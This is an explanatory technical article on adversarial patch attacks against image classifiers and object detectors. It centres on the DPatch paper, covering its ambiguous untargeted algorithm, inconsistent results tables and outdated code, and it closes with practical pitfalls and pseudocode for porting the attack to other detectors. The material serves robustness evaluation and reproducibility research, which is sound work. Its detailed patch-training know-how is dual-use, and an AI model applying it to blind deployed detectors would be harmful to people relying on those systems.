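# Missing reference code for adversarial attacks, and the cost of rebuilding attacks from papers

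## What an attack implementation is, and why robustness tests depend on it

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail. An attack implementation is the program that carries out the search. Researchers use attacks mainly to measure robustness. They run an attack against a model and report how often the model still gives the right answer. A new attack usually appears in a paper, but its program may be missing, incomplete or too old to run when someone else needs it. That person then has to rebuild the attack from the paper's equations and prose, and may build a different attack by mistake.

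### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. For images, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The modern way of finding such inputs dates from 2013, when two research groups independently applied gradient-based optimisation.

An adversarial patch is a small image region, optimised to make a vision model fail when it appears in the picture. The attacker does not try to make the change faint. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. One sticker works on many scenes, so an attacker can make it without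 knowing where it will be used. *DPatch* (2018) extended the idea from classifiers to object detectors.

### How the search works

Most attacks of this kind use gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a single number that falls as the model's output moves towards the failure the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would lower that number. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, write the general problem as

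$$\min_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y_t; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change to it, $\epsilon$ the maximum size of that change, $y_t$ the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The last condition keeps every pixel value within the range a real image can have. Programs usually enforce it by clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it.

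The program starts from the original image or a random point near it. It computes the gradient, moves the image a set distance (the step size), and pushes the result back inside the two limits. It repeats this for a set number of iterations and returns the best image it found. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes only one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many.

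A patch needs a different objective, because it has to work in many places. Brown and colleagues train theirs to solve

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

The operator $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The attack optimizes $p$ to maximize the average probability of the target class $\hat{y}$ over random images, locations and transformations. The formula is exact, but the paper gives no step size or number of iterations. The attack is therefore underspecified, meaning that two careful readers could write different programs from the same description.

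A programmer can misapply a parameter even when the paper states its value. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that attacks with a limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at a step size of 1. The limit is for pixel values from 0 to 1, but the step size is presumably for values from 0 to 255. A programmer who used both figures on the 0-to-1 scale would take steps about thirty times larger than the largest permitted change.

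Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In code, many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, and targeted ones raise its confidence in the target class. These operations are not exact inverses, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so turning one kind of attack into the other takes more thought than flipping a sign.

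Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. One black-box method is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the real target. Robustness tests mostly assume white-box access because the tester wants to know how the model performs in the worst case.

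### What a detector outputs, and how to read its scores

A classifier gives one answer per image. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them, and the steps it takes matter to anyone attacking it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detector first produces many candidate boxes, each with coordinates, an objectness score (roughly, how likely the box is to hold any object) and a score for each class. The detector drops candidates with low confidence, then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident box where several overlap heavily. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

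The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which an attack tries to lower. To compute it, the tester ranks the predicted boxes from most to least confident and matches them to true ones, typically requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. The tester goes down the list and tracks precision, the share of predictions so far that are right, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all object classes.

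However, mAP is computed in more than one way. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) lists two common versions, mAP@50, which fixes the IoU threshold at 0.5, and mAP@50:95, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Benchmarks also differ in how they compute the area under the precision-recall curve. According to *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016), the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC samples the curve at 11 points, while the 2012 edition uses the true area. A rebuilt attack can therefore fail to reproduce the published mAP only because the scoring code differs.

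Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim, so it depends on how that aim is defined. Cao and colleagues give a common formula for detectors, one minus the fraction of objects still correctly detected. *DisPatch* (2025), which tests a defence against patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there, counts a success when the detector draws a wrong box with confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. That paper also scores the patch as if it were a real object, so a low mAP there is good for the defender, whereas it is usually bad.

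Both measures can overstate how well an attack works. Cao and colleagues show images on which mAP fell almost to zero although the detector still put at least one box on every person. The patch had broken a single good box into several poor ones, none of which passed the 0.5 threshold. They propose a stricter count in which a person has vanished only if no predicted box touches them. A model may also fail from an awkward viewpoint without any patch, so *AdvScene* (2026) also reports "attack gain", the extra failure that the patch causes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, about generative AI, that success rates of 0.65 and 0.40 on two sets of attempts can be used to rank the two methods only if both figures are valid estimates of comparable quantities.

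### Five things people call "the code"

When somebody asks whether an attack has code, the answer may refer to any of these:

- Pseudocode: a numbered outline of the algorithm, printed in the paper. It fixes the order of the steps and usually leaves out data loading, pixel ranges and default settings. No computer can run it.
- The authors' research repository: the programs the authors used for their experiments, or a tidied version of them. It is the closest record of what they did, and it often depends on the models and software of its year.
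- A maintained library version: the attack as part of a package that somebody keeps up to date, with one interface for many attacks.
- A third-party reimplementation: code for the method by someone other than its authors, who may have worked from the paper alone.
- A port: an implementation adapted to a different model, framework or library, typically because a tester wants to attack a model of their own.

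The categories overlap, because a library version is often a third-party reimplementation. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) library includes an adversarial patch attack and more than a dozen others, and Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) say in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* that their documentation "highlights custom choices in the implementation". Any of the runnable kinds can become the reference implementation, the code that the authors or the field treat as the definitive version of a method.

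Maintenance can also change an attack that researchers are already using. The developers of CleverHans, another library, raise the major version number if a bug fix alters any benchmark result. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) tell researchers to compare only results from the same major version.

Rerunning the authors' code checks whether it produces the numbers in the paper, while rebuilding the method from its description checks whether the paper contains enough detail to recreate it. A rebuild may fail because the paper is incomplete, because the person rebuilding made a mistake, or because the original result was wrong. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group gets it with the authors' own materials and "replicated" when the group develops its materials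 independently. Older papers may use these terms the other way round, because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions.

### When code is usable

For somebody who wants to test a model, the existence of a repository settles very little. The code is usable if it passes four tests:

1. It runs today, on hardware and software that a person can still obtain.
2. It covers the models in the paper, and not just the easiest of them.
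3. It gives the paper's numbers, within the variation one would expect between runs.
4. A user can point it at a new model without rewriting the attack.

Conferences that inspect research code make similar distinctions. Under the rules on secartifacts, a site for artifact evaluation in security research, code can earn the "Available" badge without being functional, correct or documented. According to sysartifacts' *Badges*, code must be documented, consistent, complete and exercisable to earn the "Functional" badge, and "Results Reproduced" requires another team to obtain the paper's main results using at least some of the authors' materials. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 sets of research materials that already held this top badge, and a news item from the University of Southern California's ISI summarizes the finding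 in its headline, *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

Testers measure a model's robustness by attacking it. If an attack succeeds, it produces an input that makes the model fail, and anyone can check this by running the model on that input. If the attack fails, the evidence is much weaker, because the result looks the same whether the model is robust or the attack is broken.

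Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly without an attack. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. A correct attack makes it mislabel 80 of the images using changes within the permitted size, so its robust accuracy is 20%. A second tester runs an attack with a bug. On 60 of those 80 images, the search reaches an adversarial example partway through and then steps past it, and the program returns the last image it tried instead of the best one. This tester counts 20 successes and reports a robust accuracy of 80% for the same model. A rival model with a robust accuracy of 40% under the correct attack would then look weaker, even though it is more robust.

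Pintor and colleagues found the example's bug in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, then the four most-used Python attack libraries. The size of the gap in the example is also plausible. In one of their re-tests of published defences, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1% after they restored a missing normalisation step and doubled the iterations.

Papernot and colleagues had given this asymmetry as their reason for building CleverHans. Without a standard implementation, they wrote, a good benchmark score may mean a robust model or "merely indicate a weak implementation" of the attack. They added that CleverHans users could be assured that high accuracy meant a robust model. The bug later found in the library shows that this claim was too strong. A shared implementation makes results comparable, but an error in it can affect everyone who uses it.

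Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the 20% in the example might fall further under a better one. Successes need checking too, because a program that does not clip pixel values may "succeed" with values that no image can contain. That check is quick, but inspecting a failed attack does not reveal why it failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking indirectly that doubling the number of iterations does not raise the success rate, and that an attack with no limit on the size of the change always succeeds eventually. An attack that fails these checks probably has a fault. Passing them is weaker evidence that the attack is sound, because it can still be badly suited to the model.

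### Source code as the definitive reference

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask people who propose defences to release full source code and trained models. They want the released model to be the one used in the paper's experiments, along with a simple script that runs the whole defence on a given input. They argue that a conference paper of eight pages or so can rarely specify every detail of a defence, so the source code "can be seen as the definitive reference for the algorithm." They note in a footnote that researchers in an earlier study of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times longer re-implementing the defences than evaluating them.

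The guidelines also recommend releasing source code for new attacks, though this advice appears lower in the checklist, among items that apply to fewer evaluations. They recommend trying a new attack first on models already known to be weak, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

The reasoning about defences applies at least as strongly to attacks. Attack papers have the same page limit, and Carlini and colleagues say that the choice of settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude. Errors are also harder to notice in a rebuilt attack. When someone rebuilds a defence badly and then breaks it, its authors will object. A badly rebuilt attack makes the person's own model look robust, so they have little reason to look for the mistake.

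Treating the code as definitive, however, makes any bug in it part of the method. Where the code and paper disagree, a reader who follows the paper faithfully will build a different attack from the one used in the paper's experiments.

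## What the DPatch paper and its code leave open

Xin Liu and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, posted the short paper *DPatch* in June 2018 and published it the next year at SafeAI, a workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They report that pasting one small square of pixels into a picture stops two well-known object detectors from finding almost anything else in it. But anyone coding the attack will find two incompatible descriptions of its untargeted form, many missing settings, and inconsistent results.

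### How the attack works

Liu and colleagues first tried the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues on the detector Faster R-CNN, which still recognised every object in the scene. They attribute the failure to the number of targets, since Faster R-CNN produces about 20,000 candidate regions and a patch would have to spoil many of them instead of changing a single answer.

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. First, a region proposal network slides a small window over features of the image. At each position, it scores nine boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, for how likely each is to contain an object. The high-scoring boxes become regions of interest, and the second stage classifies those regions and corrects their edges. YOLO, the other detector in the paper, finds and classifies objects in one pass. It divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes with a confidence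 score for each.

DPatch interferes with the choice of where to look. In Faster R-CNN, the patch should become the only valid region of interest. In YOLO, the cells under the patch should have higher confidence than any cell that holds a real object. *DPatch* has one equation for the untargeted attack and another for the targeted one:

$$\hat{P}_u = \arg\max_P \ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, \hat{y}, \hat{B})\right] \qquad (2)$$

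$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_P \ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\right] \qquad (3)$$

As in Brown and colleagues' formula, $A$ pastes the patch into the image, here at a position set by the shift $s$. The detector's loss $L$ covers errors in both class labels and boxes. In equation 2, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{B}$ are the true labels and boxes, so the untargeted patch makes the detector as wrong as possible about the real objects. In equation 3, $y_t$ and $B_t$ are a class and a box that the attacker chooses, so the targeted patch makes the detector detect an object that is not there.

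To train a patch, Liu and colleagues take a working detector and paste a square of random pixels into an input image. They define the correct answer for that image as a single box around the patch, with one label. For example, [0, 0, 40, 40, 15] stands for a person (class 15) in a 40-by-40 box in the top left corner, the default size and place. They compute the loss against that answer, pass the gradient back to the pixels of the patch, and update them, repeating this for about 200,000 iterations.

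The abstract calls DPatch a black-box attack, but this training is white-box because it needs gradients from the detector. The black-box claim is based on transfer between detectors. A patch trained on YOLO cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 1.72%, and one trained on Faster R-CNN cut that of YOLO from 65.7% to 0.02%. These large effects cover only one pair of detectors. The effect was weaker when the dataset changed. Patches trained on COCO images left mAP at 28.00% and 24.34% on detectors trained on Pascal VOC 2007, the 20-class benchmark that the paper uses throughout.

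YOLO scored lower under a patch trained on Faster R-CNN (0.02%) than under a targeted patch trained on YOLO itself (1.85%). Patches usually weaken when transferred to another model, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why this one was stronger.

### Two algorithms for the untargeted patch

The training procedure fits the detector to a single box at the patch, and Liu and colleagues use it for both kinds of attack. For an untargeted patch, they set the label to 0. Equation 2 contains no such box and no such label. With $\eta$ for the step size and $B_P$ for the box around the patch, the equation leads to this update:

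$$P \leftarrow P + \eta \, \nabla_P L(A(x,s,P);\, \hat{y}, \hat{B})$$

The training section leads to this one:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta \, \nabla_P L(A(x,s,P);\, 0, B_P)$$

The first rule pushes the detector away from the true answers but does not control what it reports instead. The second pulls the detector towards the patch without using the true answers. A patch could do well under the first rule by making the detector mislabel every object while still drawing a box round each, which the second rule does not reward. A programmer might also combine the two descriptions and maximise the loss on the patch's box, but this would drive the detector away from the patch, the reverse of the stated aim.

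Other passages in *DPatch* do not settle which rule Liu and colleagues used. They write that the detector need not locate an untargeted patch accurately or assign it a class, which fits equation 2. To explain why the attack works, they count where the regions of interest fall and find them concentrated on the patch. That fits the training section, but they do not say whether that patch was untargeted.

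The label 0 is ambiguous as well. Person is class 15 in the example and fifteenth in the paper's tables, so the numbering starts at 1 and leaves 0 free. Faster R-CNN code usually reserves 0 for background, meaning no object. YOLO has no background class, and in code that counts its classes from zero, label 0 would be the first class in the list, plane. In that code, an "untargeted" YOLO patch would be a targeted attack with plane as the target class.

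The workshop text of *DPatch* and a version on the preprint server arXiv contain the same two equations and the same training section, with label 0 for the untargeted attack. Neither includes pseudocode, which might have settled the matter.

Liu and colleagues also misdescribe the formula they borrow from Brown and colleagues, which maximises the probability of a class $\hat{y}$. They call $\hat{y}$ the true label, but in Brown and colleagues' paper it is the class the attacker wants the classifier to predict. A patch trained to maximise the probability of the true label would help the classifier.

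### What a programmer has to guess

*DPatch* gives the dataset, the pretrained networks, the number of iterations and the sizes of the patches. A programmer would also need the following, none of which appears in the workshop text:

- the optimiser, its learning rate and the batch size
- the distribution of the random starting pixels
- the range of pixel values, and whether the program clips the patch to that range
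- the weight of the class error against the box error in the loss.

Some of these choices could greatly change the outcome. Pascal VOC 2007 has about 5,000 training images, so 200,000 iterations is about 40 passes through them with one image per batch and 640 with sixteen. The class error and the box error fell at different speeds, so different loss weights would presumably have produced a different patch. When Liu and colleagues trained a patch to look like a bike, the class error was close to zero after 100,000 iterations, while the box error was still fairly high after 200,000.

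Lee and Kolter, who later built their own patch attack, object in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) that DPatch's patches do not stay within the valid pixel range and so do not correspond to real images. Most programmers rebuilding the attack would clip the patch to that range, which may make the problem harder than the one behind the published scores.

Some of the settings that DPatch does state are inconsistent. The default patch is 40 by 40 pixels, but a later passage gives 20 by 20 as the size in all the targeted tests up to that point. For the test of random positions, the patch is 40 by 40 in the method section and 20 by 20 in the experiments section. The patch's position is also unclear. Both equations average over random shifts, and according to the text under them, training samples the shift uniformly, yet the default patch sits in the top left corner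 and random placement appears later as a variant.

DPatch also leaves unclear which version of YOLO, its second detector, it attacks. Liu and colleagues cite papers on both the first and second versions. They describe a default grid of 7 by 7 cells, which is the first version's, but say they used 10 by 10. They do not give the input image size or say whether they paste the patch before or after resizing the image. A 40-by-40 patch covers 1.6% of an image 320 pixels square but only 0.8% of one 448 pixels square, so the choice of size could double the share of the image that the patch covers.

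### The numbers in the tables

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues write that DPatch lowers the mAP of both detectors to "below 1%". That result differs between the paper's text, its printed averages and the per-class scores behind those averages. The last column below is the mean of the 20 class scores in each row of the paper's tables.

| Detector | Patch | mAP in the text | mAP in the table | Mean of the 20 classes |
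|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | untargeted | 0 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Faster R-CNN | targeted (tv) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| YOLO | untargeted | 0 | 0.00 | 3.40 |
| YOLO | targeted | none given | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The untargeted YOLO row is the clearest error. Seven classes score 9.10, four have smaller scores, and the other nine are at zero:

$$\frac{7 \times 9.10 + 1.50 + 1.30 + 0.40 + 1.00}{20} = \frac{67.9}{20} \approx 3.4$$

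The printed average is 0.00. The repeated 9.10 is almost exactly one eleventh of 100, which probably comes from the 11-point scoring of Pascal VOC 2007. There, a class scores one eleventh if the detector's most confident box is right but the detector finds fewer than a tenth of the objects. One correct box can therefore move a class from 0 to 9.10 and the overall mAP by almost half a point, so small differences in mAP near zero mean very little.

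The same effect may explain the gap in the targeted row for Faster R-CNN, where three classes score 9.09. If one of the three were zero, the mean would be 0.99, close to the printed 0.98, so a single miscopied cell could account for the gap.

An mAP of 3.4% is still a large drop from 65.7%, so these errors don't suggest that the attack failed. They matter because someone checking a rebuilt attack needs to know what score to expect. For YOLO, the only score below 1% that agrees with the rest of its row is the 0.02% from the patch trained on Faster R-CNN.

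The choice of target class makes a far larger difference. Liu and colleagues trained patches for four classes against Faster R-CNN, each for 200,000 iterations. The cow patch left mAP at 0.38% and the tv patch at 0.98%, but the bike patch left it at 24.72% and the boat patch at 33.50%, for a mean of about 15%. Liu and colleagues report all four results and advise attackers to pick an efficient class, but the abstract reflects only the best cases. Someone who rebuilt the attack with bike as the target and got 25% would have matched the paper, but might spend weeks looking for a bug because they expected the abstract's figures.

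The claim that the patch works anywhere in the picture also rests on the bike patch, which left mAP at 25.14% in a fixed position and 25.51% in random positions. The class scores for the fixed position average 25.41%, so the printed figure probably has two digits swapped and the difference is even smaller. These results support the claim, but only for a weak patch on one detector. For YOLO, Liu and colleagues give no measurements and argue only that the network processes the whole image at once.

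It is also uncertain which network that test attacked. The workshop caption gives the starting mAP as 75.10%, the score of Faster R-CNN built on the ResNet101 network. The arXiv version has the same results, but its caption gives the starting mAP as 70.0%, which matches the score with VGG16.

Patch size had little effect in the only test of it. With cow as the target, mAP was 0.38% for the 20-by-20 patch, 0.36% at 40 by 40 and 0.29% at 80 by 80, even though the largest patch had sixteen times the area of the smallest. But mAP was already close to zero with the smallest cow patch, so this test cannot show whether a larger bike or boat patch would work better.

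The horizontal axis of the training curve is labeled "Training Iterations (K)" and runs from 1 to 20, which would be 20,000 iterations. The caption and the text both put the end of training at about 200,000, and the text places the steepest fall before 40,000, which is past the end of the printed axis. The axis is almost certainly wrong by a factor of ten, and a reader who relied on it would stop training far too early.

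### What the public code covers

The workshop text has no link to code, but the GitHub account veralauee hosts a repository for *DPatch*, which its README describes as a PyTorch implementation of the paper. The account belongs to the paper's first author, Xin Liu. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the team list of the fashion-analysis toolbox MMFashion, in which Xin Liu's name links to veralauee. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *Xin Liu 0075*, lists the DPatch and MMFashion papers under the same person.

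The repository has 73 commits and no formal releases. Its README explains how to install the software, download the dataset, train a patch, test it and run a demonstration. It also links to a trained patch on Google Drive, so a user can in principle check the attack without training for 200,000 iterations. The release is useful, but it does badly on the four tests of usability.

It is doubtful that the DPatch code runs today. Its README requires PyTorch 0.4.0, a version from 2018, and its detector code comes from a third party's port of YOLOv2 to PyTorch. Users of that port have reported many faults, which are listed in Ecosyste.ms' *longcw/yolo2-pytorch issues and pull requests*. One user could not download the pretrained weights file, which has the same name as the one the DPatch README requires. Several met errors because their graphics card could not run the compiled code. Others found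 that the program looked for a value, `num_batches_tracked`, that the weights file lacks. Newer versions of PyTorch store that value with each normalisation layer, which may be why the DPatch README requires 0.4.0. Most of these reports, which concern the port and not DPatch itself, were still open when Ecosyste.ms recorded them.

A smaller obstacle is that the README's test commands have a typographic dash in place of one of the hyphens, so pasting them into a terminal will probably cause an error.

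The README gives instructions for YOLO but does not mention Faster R-CNN. The paper's comparisons of target class, position and patch size all used Faster R-CNN, so the documented code leaves out most of the experiments.

The README also lists no scores to show that the code reproduces the paper. A user would have to compare results with the published table, where the untargeted YOLO score is either 0.00 or 3.4. YOLO's score before any attack is uncertain too. The heading of one report about the port gives an mAP of 0.5947, about six points below the 65.7% that Liu and colleagues give for YOLO before any attack, but it doesn't include the settings that produced that figure.

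Adapting the attack to another detector would take real work, because the attack depends on the detector's loss and box format, and the README has no instructions for other detectors. Anyone porting it would also need to know which untargeted algorithm to implement. The natural place to look is the training script, `train.py`. The README gives only one training command, with no option for the type of attack, although its test commands distinguish targeted from untargeted patches.

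DPatch's first author published a documented implementation for YOLO, with a trained patch, but it depends on old software and on files stored elsewhere. For Faster R-CNN, a programmer who starts from the paper and the README has to rebuild the attack from the text. Others have since done so, and software libraries now include their own versions.

DPatch is one workshop paper, so it cannot show how often attack papers have gaps like these or how often their code goes out of date. It does show that a paper can pass review, and its author can release code, without specifying exactly what the untargeted attack is. If two people rebuild that attack for Faster R-CNN and get different scores, they cannot determine from the paper which of them made a mistake, or whether either did.

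## Adapting DPatch to another detector

Testing a new detector with DPatch requires connecting the published procedure to a model that Liu and colleagues never attacked. The training loop is short, and most of the work is in matching it to the detector's loss, pixel range, box format and class numbers. A mistake in any of these rarely stops the program. Instead, it usually runs to the end and returns a weak patch, which makes the detector look robust.

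### Getting a loss out of the detector

DPatch needs a single number that changes smoothly with the pixels, so that the program can compute a gradient. The natural choice is the detector's training loss. Many detector libraries compute this loss only in training mode, where the caller supplies the correct boxes and labels along with the image. In evaluation mode, which is used for normal detection, the same call returns only the final list of boxes.

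Training mode also changes how the network behaves. Dropout layers switch off random parts of it. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values, use averages from the current batch instead of the stored ones, and they also update the stored ones. A programmer who only switches modes therefore trains the patch on a slightly different detector from the one they will test, and may alter the detector itself. To avoid this, they can put the detector in training mode and then return the dropout and batch normalisation layers to evaluation mode.

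shok, an open-source program for training patches against detectors, contains an example of how this can go wrong. The comments in its code describe the remedy, but the code searches for the normalisation and dropout layers in the model's `parameters()`. In PyTorch, that call returns arrays of weights and never layers, so the search finds nothing and every layer stays in training mode. Searching `modules()` instead would fix it. The slip may be harmless, because some detectors freeze their normalisation statistics in both modes, but the program gives no warning either way.

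The loss is a sum of terms, typically for the class, the box and the objectness score, and the programmer has to choose which to include. Liu and colleagues consider their key insight to be that a patch must attack the class and the box at the same time. HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for a testing library that wraps ART's attacks, uses only the class term of the DETR detector's loss. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, used only YOLOv3's objectness scores, which had the largest effect on success in their preliminary tests. Both are reasonable attacks, but neither is the one in *DPatch*.

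### Pixel ranges and step sizes

Some detectors take pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so the programmer needs to know the range to interpret a step size. DPatch in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has a default learning rate of 5.0, according to the library's *art.attacks.evasion* page. If the program uses only the sign of the gradient, each update moves every value up or down by 5. On a 0–255 input, that is about 2% of the range, and a mid-grey pixel needs 26 steps to reach black or white.

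On a 0–1 input, the same step is five times the range. After one update and clipping, every value with a nonzero gradient is exactly 0 or 1, which leaves eight possible colours for a pixel. Later updates can switch a value from 0 to 1 or back, but can't set it to anything in between. The program still runs, and the patch looks like the bright noise people expect from an adversarial patch.

The mismatch is worse if the program uses the gradient itself and not just its sign. The range is 255 times smaller on the 0–1 scale, and the gradient is 255 times larger, because a change of 1 now means the whole range instead of one grey level. For the same learning rate $\eta$ and the same underlying gradient $g$ on the 0–255 scale, the step as a share of the range is

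$$\frac{\eta g}{255} \ \text{ on 0–255} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 255\,\eta g \ \text{ on 0–1,}$$

a ratio of 65,025. It is safest to convert every published step size to a share of the range before copying it. The default in shok is 20 on a 0–255 scale, or about 8%. The HEART tutorial uses 0.9 on a 0–1 scale with Adam, an optimiser whose first step is about as large as the learning rate, so its first update can move a pixel by 90% of the range.

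Many detectors also normalise the image by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. HEART's tutorial uses the common values 0.485 and 0.229 for red, which change the valid range for red from between 0 and 1 to between about −2.12 and 2.25. If a programmer pastes the patch in after this step and clips it to between 0 and 1, its red values can range only from 0.485 to 0.714 of full brightness. Green and blue have similar limits, so the patch can contain only muted, mid-bright colours. The simplest way to avoid this is to paste and clip the patch first and let the detector normalise the result.

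Resizing is easier to get right, but it changes the share of the image that the patch covers, which affects how strong the attack can be. DPatch's default patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 0.92% of a 416-by-416 image, the size Pavlitskaya and colleagues used for YOLOv3, but only 0.25% of the 800-by-800 images in HEART's tutorial. In a test on eight images, Pavlitskaya and colleagues got an ASR above 90% with patches of 100 by 100, but no higher than 50% with patches smaller than 60 by 60. So a correct port may fail because the default patch is too small.

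### Boxes, class numbers and the "ground truth"

*DPatch* defines a box by its position, width and height, while ART's detectors take the coordinates of two opposite corners. The default patch, 40 by 40 pixels in the top left corner, is [0, 0, 40, 40] in both formats, so forgetting to convert causes no problem until the patch is moved. HEART's tutorial places a 50-by-50 patch at (20, 20), which is [20, 20, 50, 50] in DPatch's format. Read as corners, those numbers would give a square only 30 pixels wide. The tutorial also moves a 150-by-150 patch to (300, 300), where the same mistake would put the box's left edge at x = 300 and its right edge at x = 150. YOLO code often uses a third format, which gives the box's centre and size as fractions of the image. In that format, the default patch on a 416-pixel image is about [0.048, 0.048, 0.096, 0.096].

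Class numbers also differ between detectors. Class 15 is a person in *DPatch* but a bench in the label list for HEART's DETR detector, where person is class 1. That list also has "N/A" entries because the original numbering skips some values. The tutorial's code mistakenly passes the number of sample images, 5, as the target class, so the patch targets class 5, airplane. A user who loaded 15 images instead would change the target to bench without noticing.

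The programmer then has to decide what to give the detector as the correct answer. The DPatch paper supports using either a single box around the patch or the true boxes of the real objects. The HEART tutorial instead takes the detector's own predictions with confidence above 0.5, keeps their boxes and changes all their labels to the target class. A patch trained this way should make the detector misname the objects it finds, whereas a targeted DPatch should make it miss them and detect the patch instead. Using predictions is convenient when a dataset has no labels in the right format, but the attack leaves out any object the detector missed at the start.

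### Placing, updating and scoring the patch

The choice between a fixed and a random training position matters far more than the DPatch paper suggests. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch at the centre of the image and got an ASR of 95% when they tested it in the same place. Moving it slightly, even by one pixel, reduced ASR to around 18%. Patches trained at random positions reached 72.1%, or 73.5% when the position also varied within each batch. A port that trains at a fixed position can therefore fail because of a rounding error in the resizing code at test time.

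The program must lower the loss when the ground truth is a box around the patch, and raise it when the ground truth is the true boxes. shok accepts a setting called `targeted`, but the training module never reads it and always raises the loss. A user who supplied target labels and turned the setting on would train a patch that steers the detector away from the target.

The program should clip the patch after every update. If it clips only at the end, it trains a patch with impossible colours and then cuts off the values that the patch depends on. shok clips after every update and raises an error if any value still lies outside 0 to 255.

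The last decision is the confidence threshold below which the scoring code ignores a box. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter report that YOLOv3 with no patch scores an mAP of 55.4 at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3 at 0.1 and 40.9 at 0.5. Anyone who compared a clean score at 0.001 with a patched score at 0.5 would attribute to the patch a 14.5-point drop that came from the change in threshold.

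The pseudocode below puts these steps together. "Paper" marks what comes from *DPatch*, and "invent" marks what the programmer has to supply.

```
patch = random pixels, 40 x 40             # paper; distribution: invent
freeze the detector's weights              # paper
set modes so the detector returns a loss   # invent

repeat 200,000 times:                      # paper
    images, boxes, labels = next batch     # paper; batch size: invent
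    images = resize and rescale            # invent
    s = top left corner, or random         # paper gives both
    x = paste(patch, images, s)            # paper

    RULE A                                 # paper, training section
        target = box around patch, label 0 # paper; box format: invent
        loss   = detector_loss(x, target)  # paper; term weights: invent
        patch  = patch - step * gradient   # step size, optimiser: invent

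    or RULE B                              # paper, equation 2
        loss   = detector_loss(x, boxes, labels)
        patch  = patch + step * gradient   # step size, optimiser: invent

    patch = clip(patch, low, high)         # invent

report mAP on patched test images          # paper; threshold: invent
```

Rules A and B are the two incompatible descriptions of the untargeted attack. The program runs with either, so someone who implements only one has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

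### How much the choice of rule matters

Lee and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran both rules on the same detector in 2019. Their experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of the ambiguity in the DPatch paper, although they intended it as a comparison between DPatch and a new attack of their own. They used a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO 2014, with images of 416 by 416 pixels. For DPatch they took rule A. Their own attack raises the loss on the true labels $y$, uses only the sign of the gradient, and clips:

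$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $\alpha$ the step size, $h_\theta$ the detector, $J$ its loss and $t$ a random transformation of the patch.

They trained for 300,000 iterations and took the best of five random restarts. The step size started at 0.1, a tenth of the pixel range, and shrank by 5% every 5,000 iterations, ending at about 0.005, or a little over one grey level.

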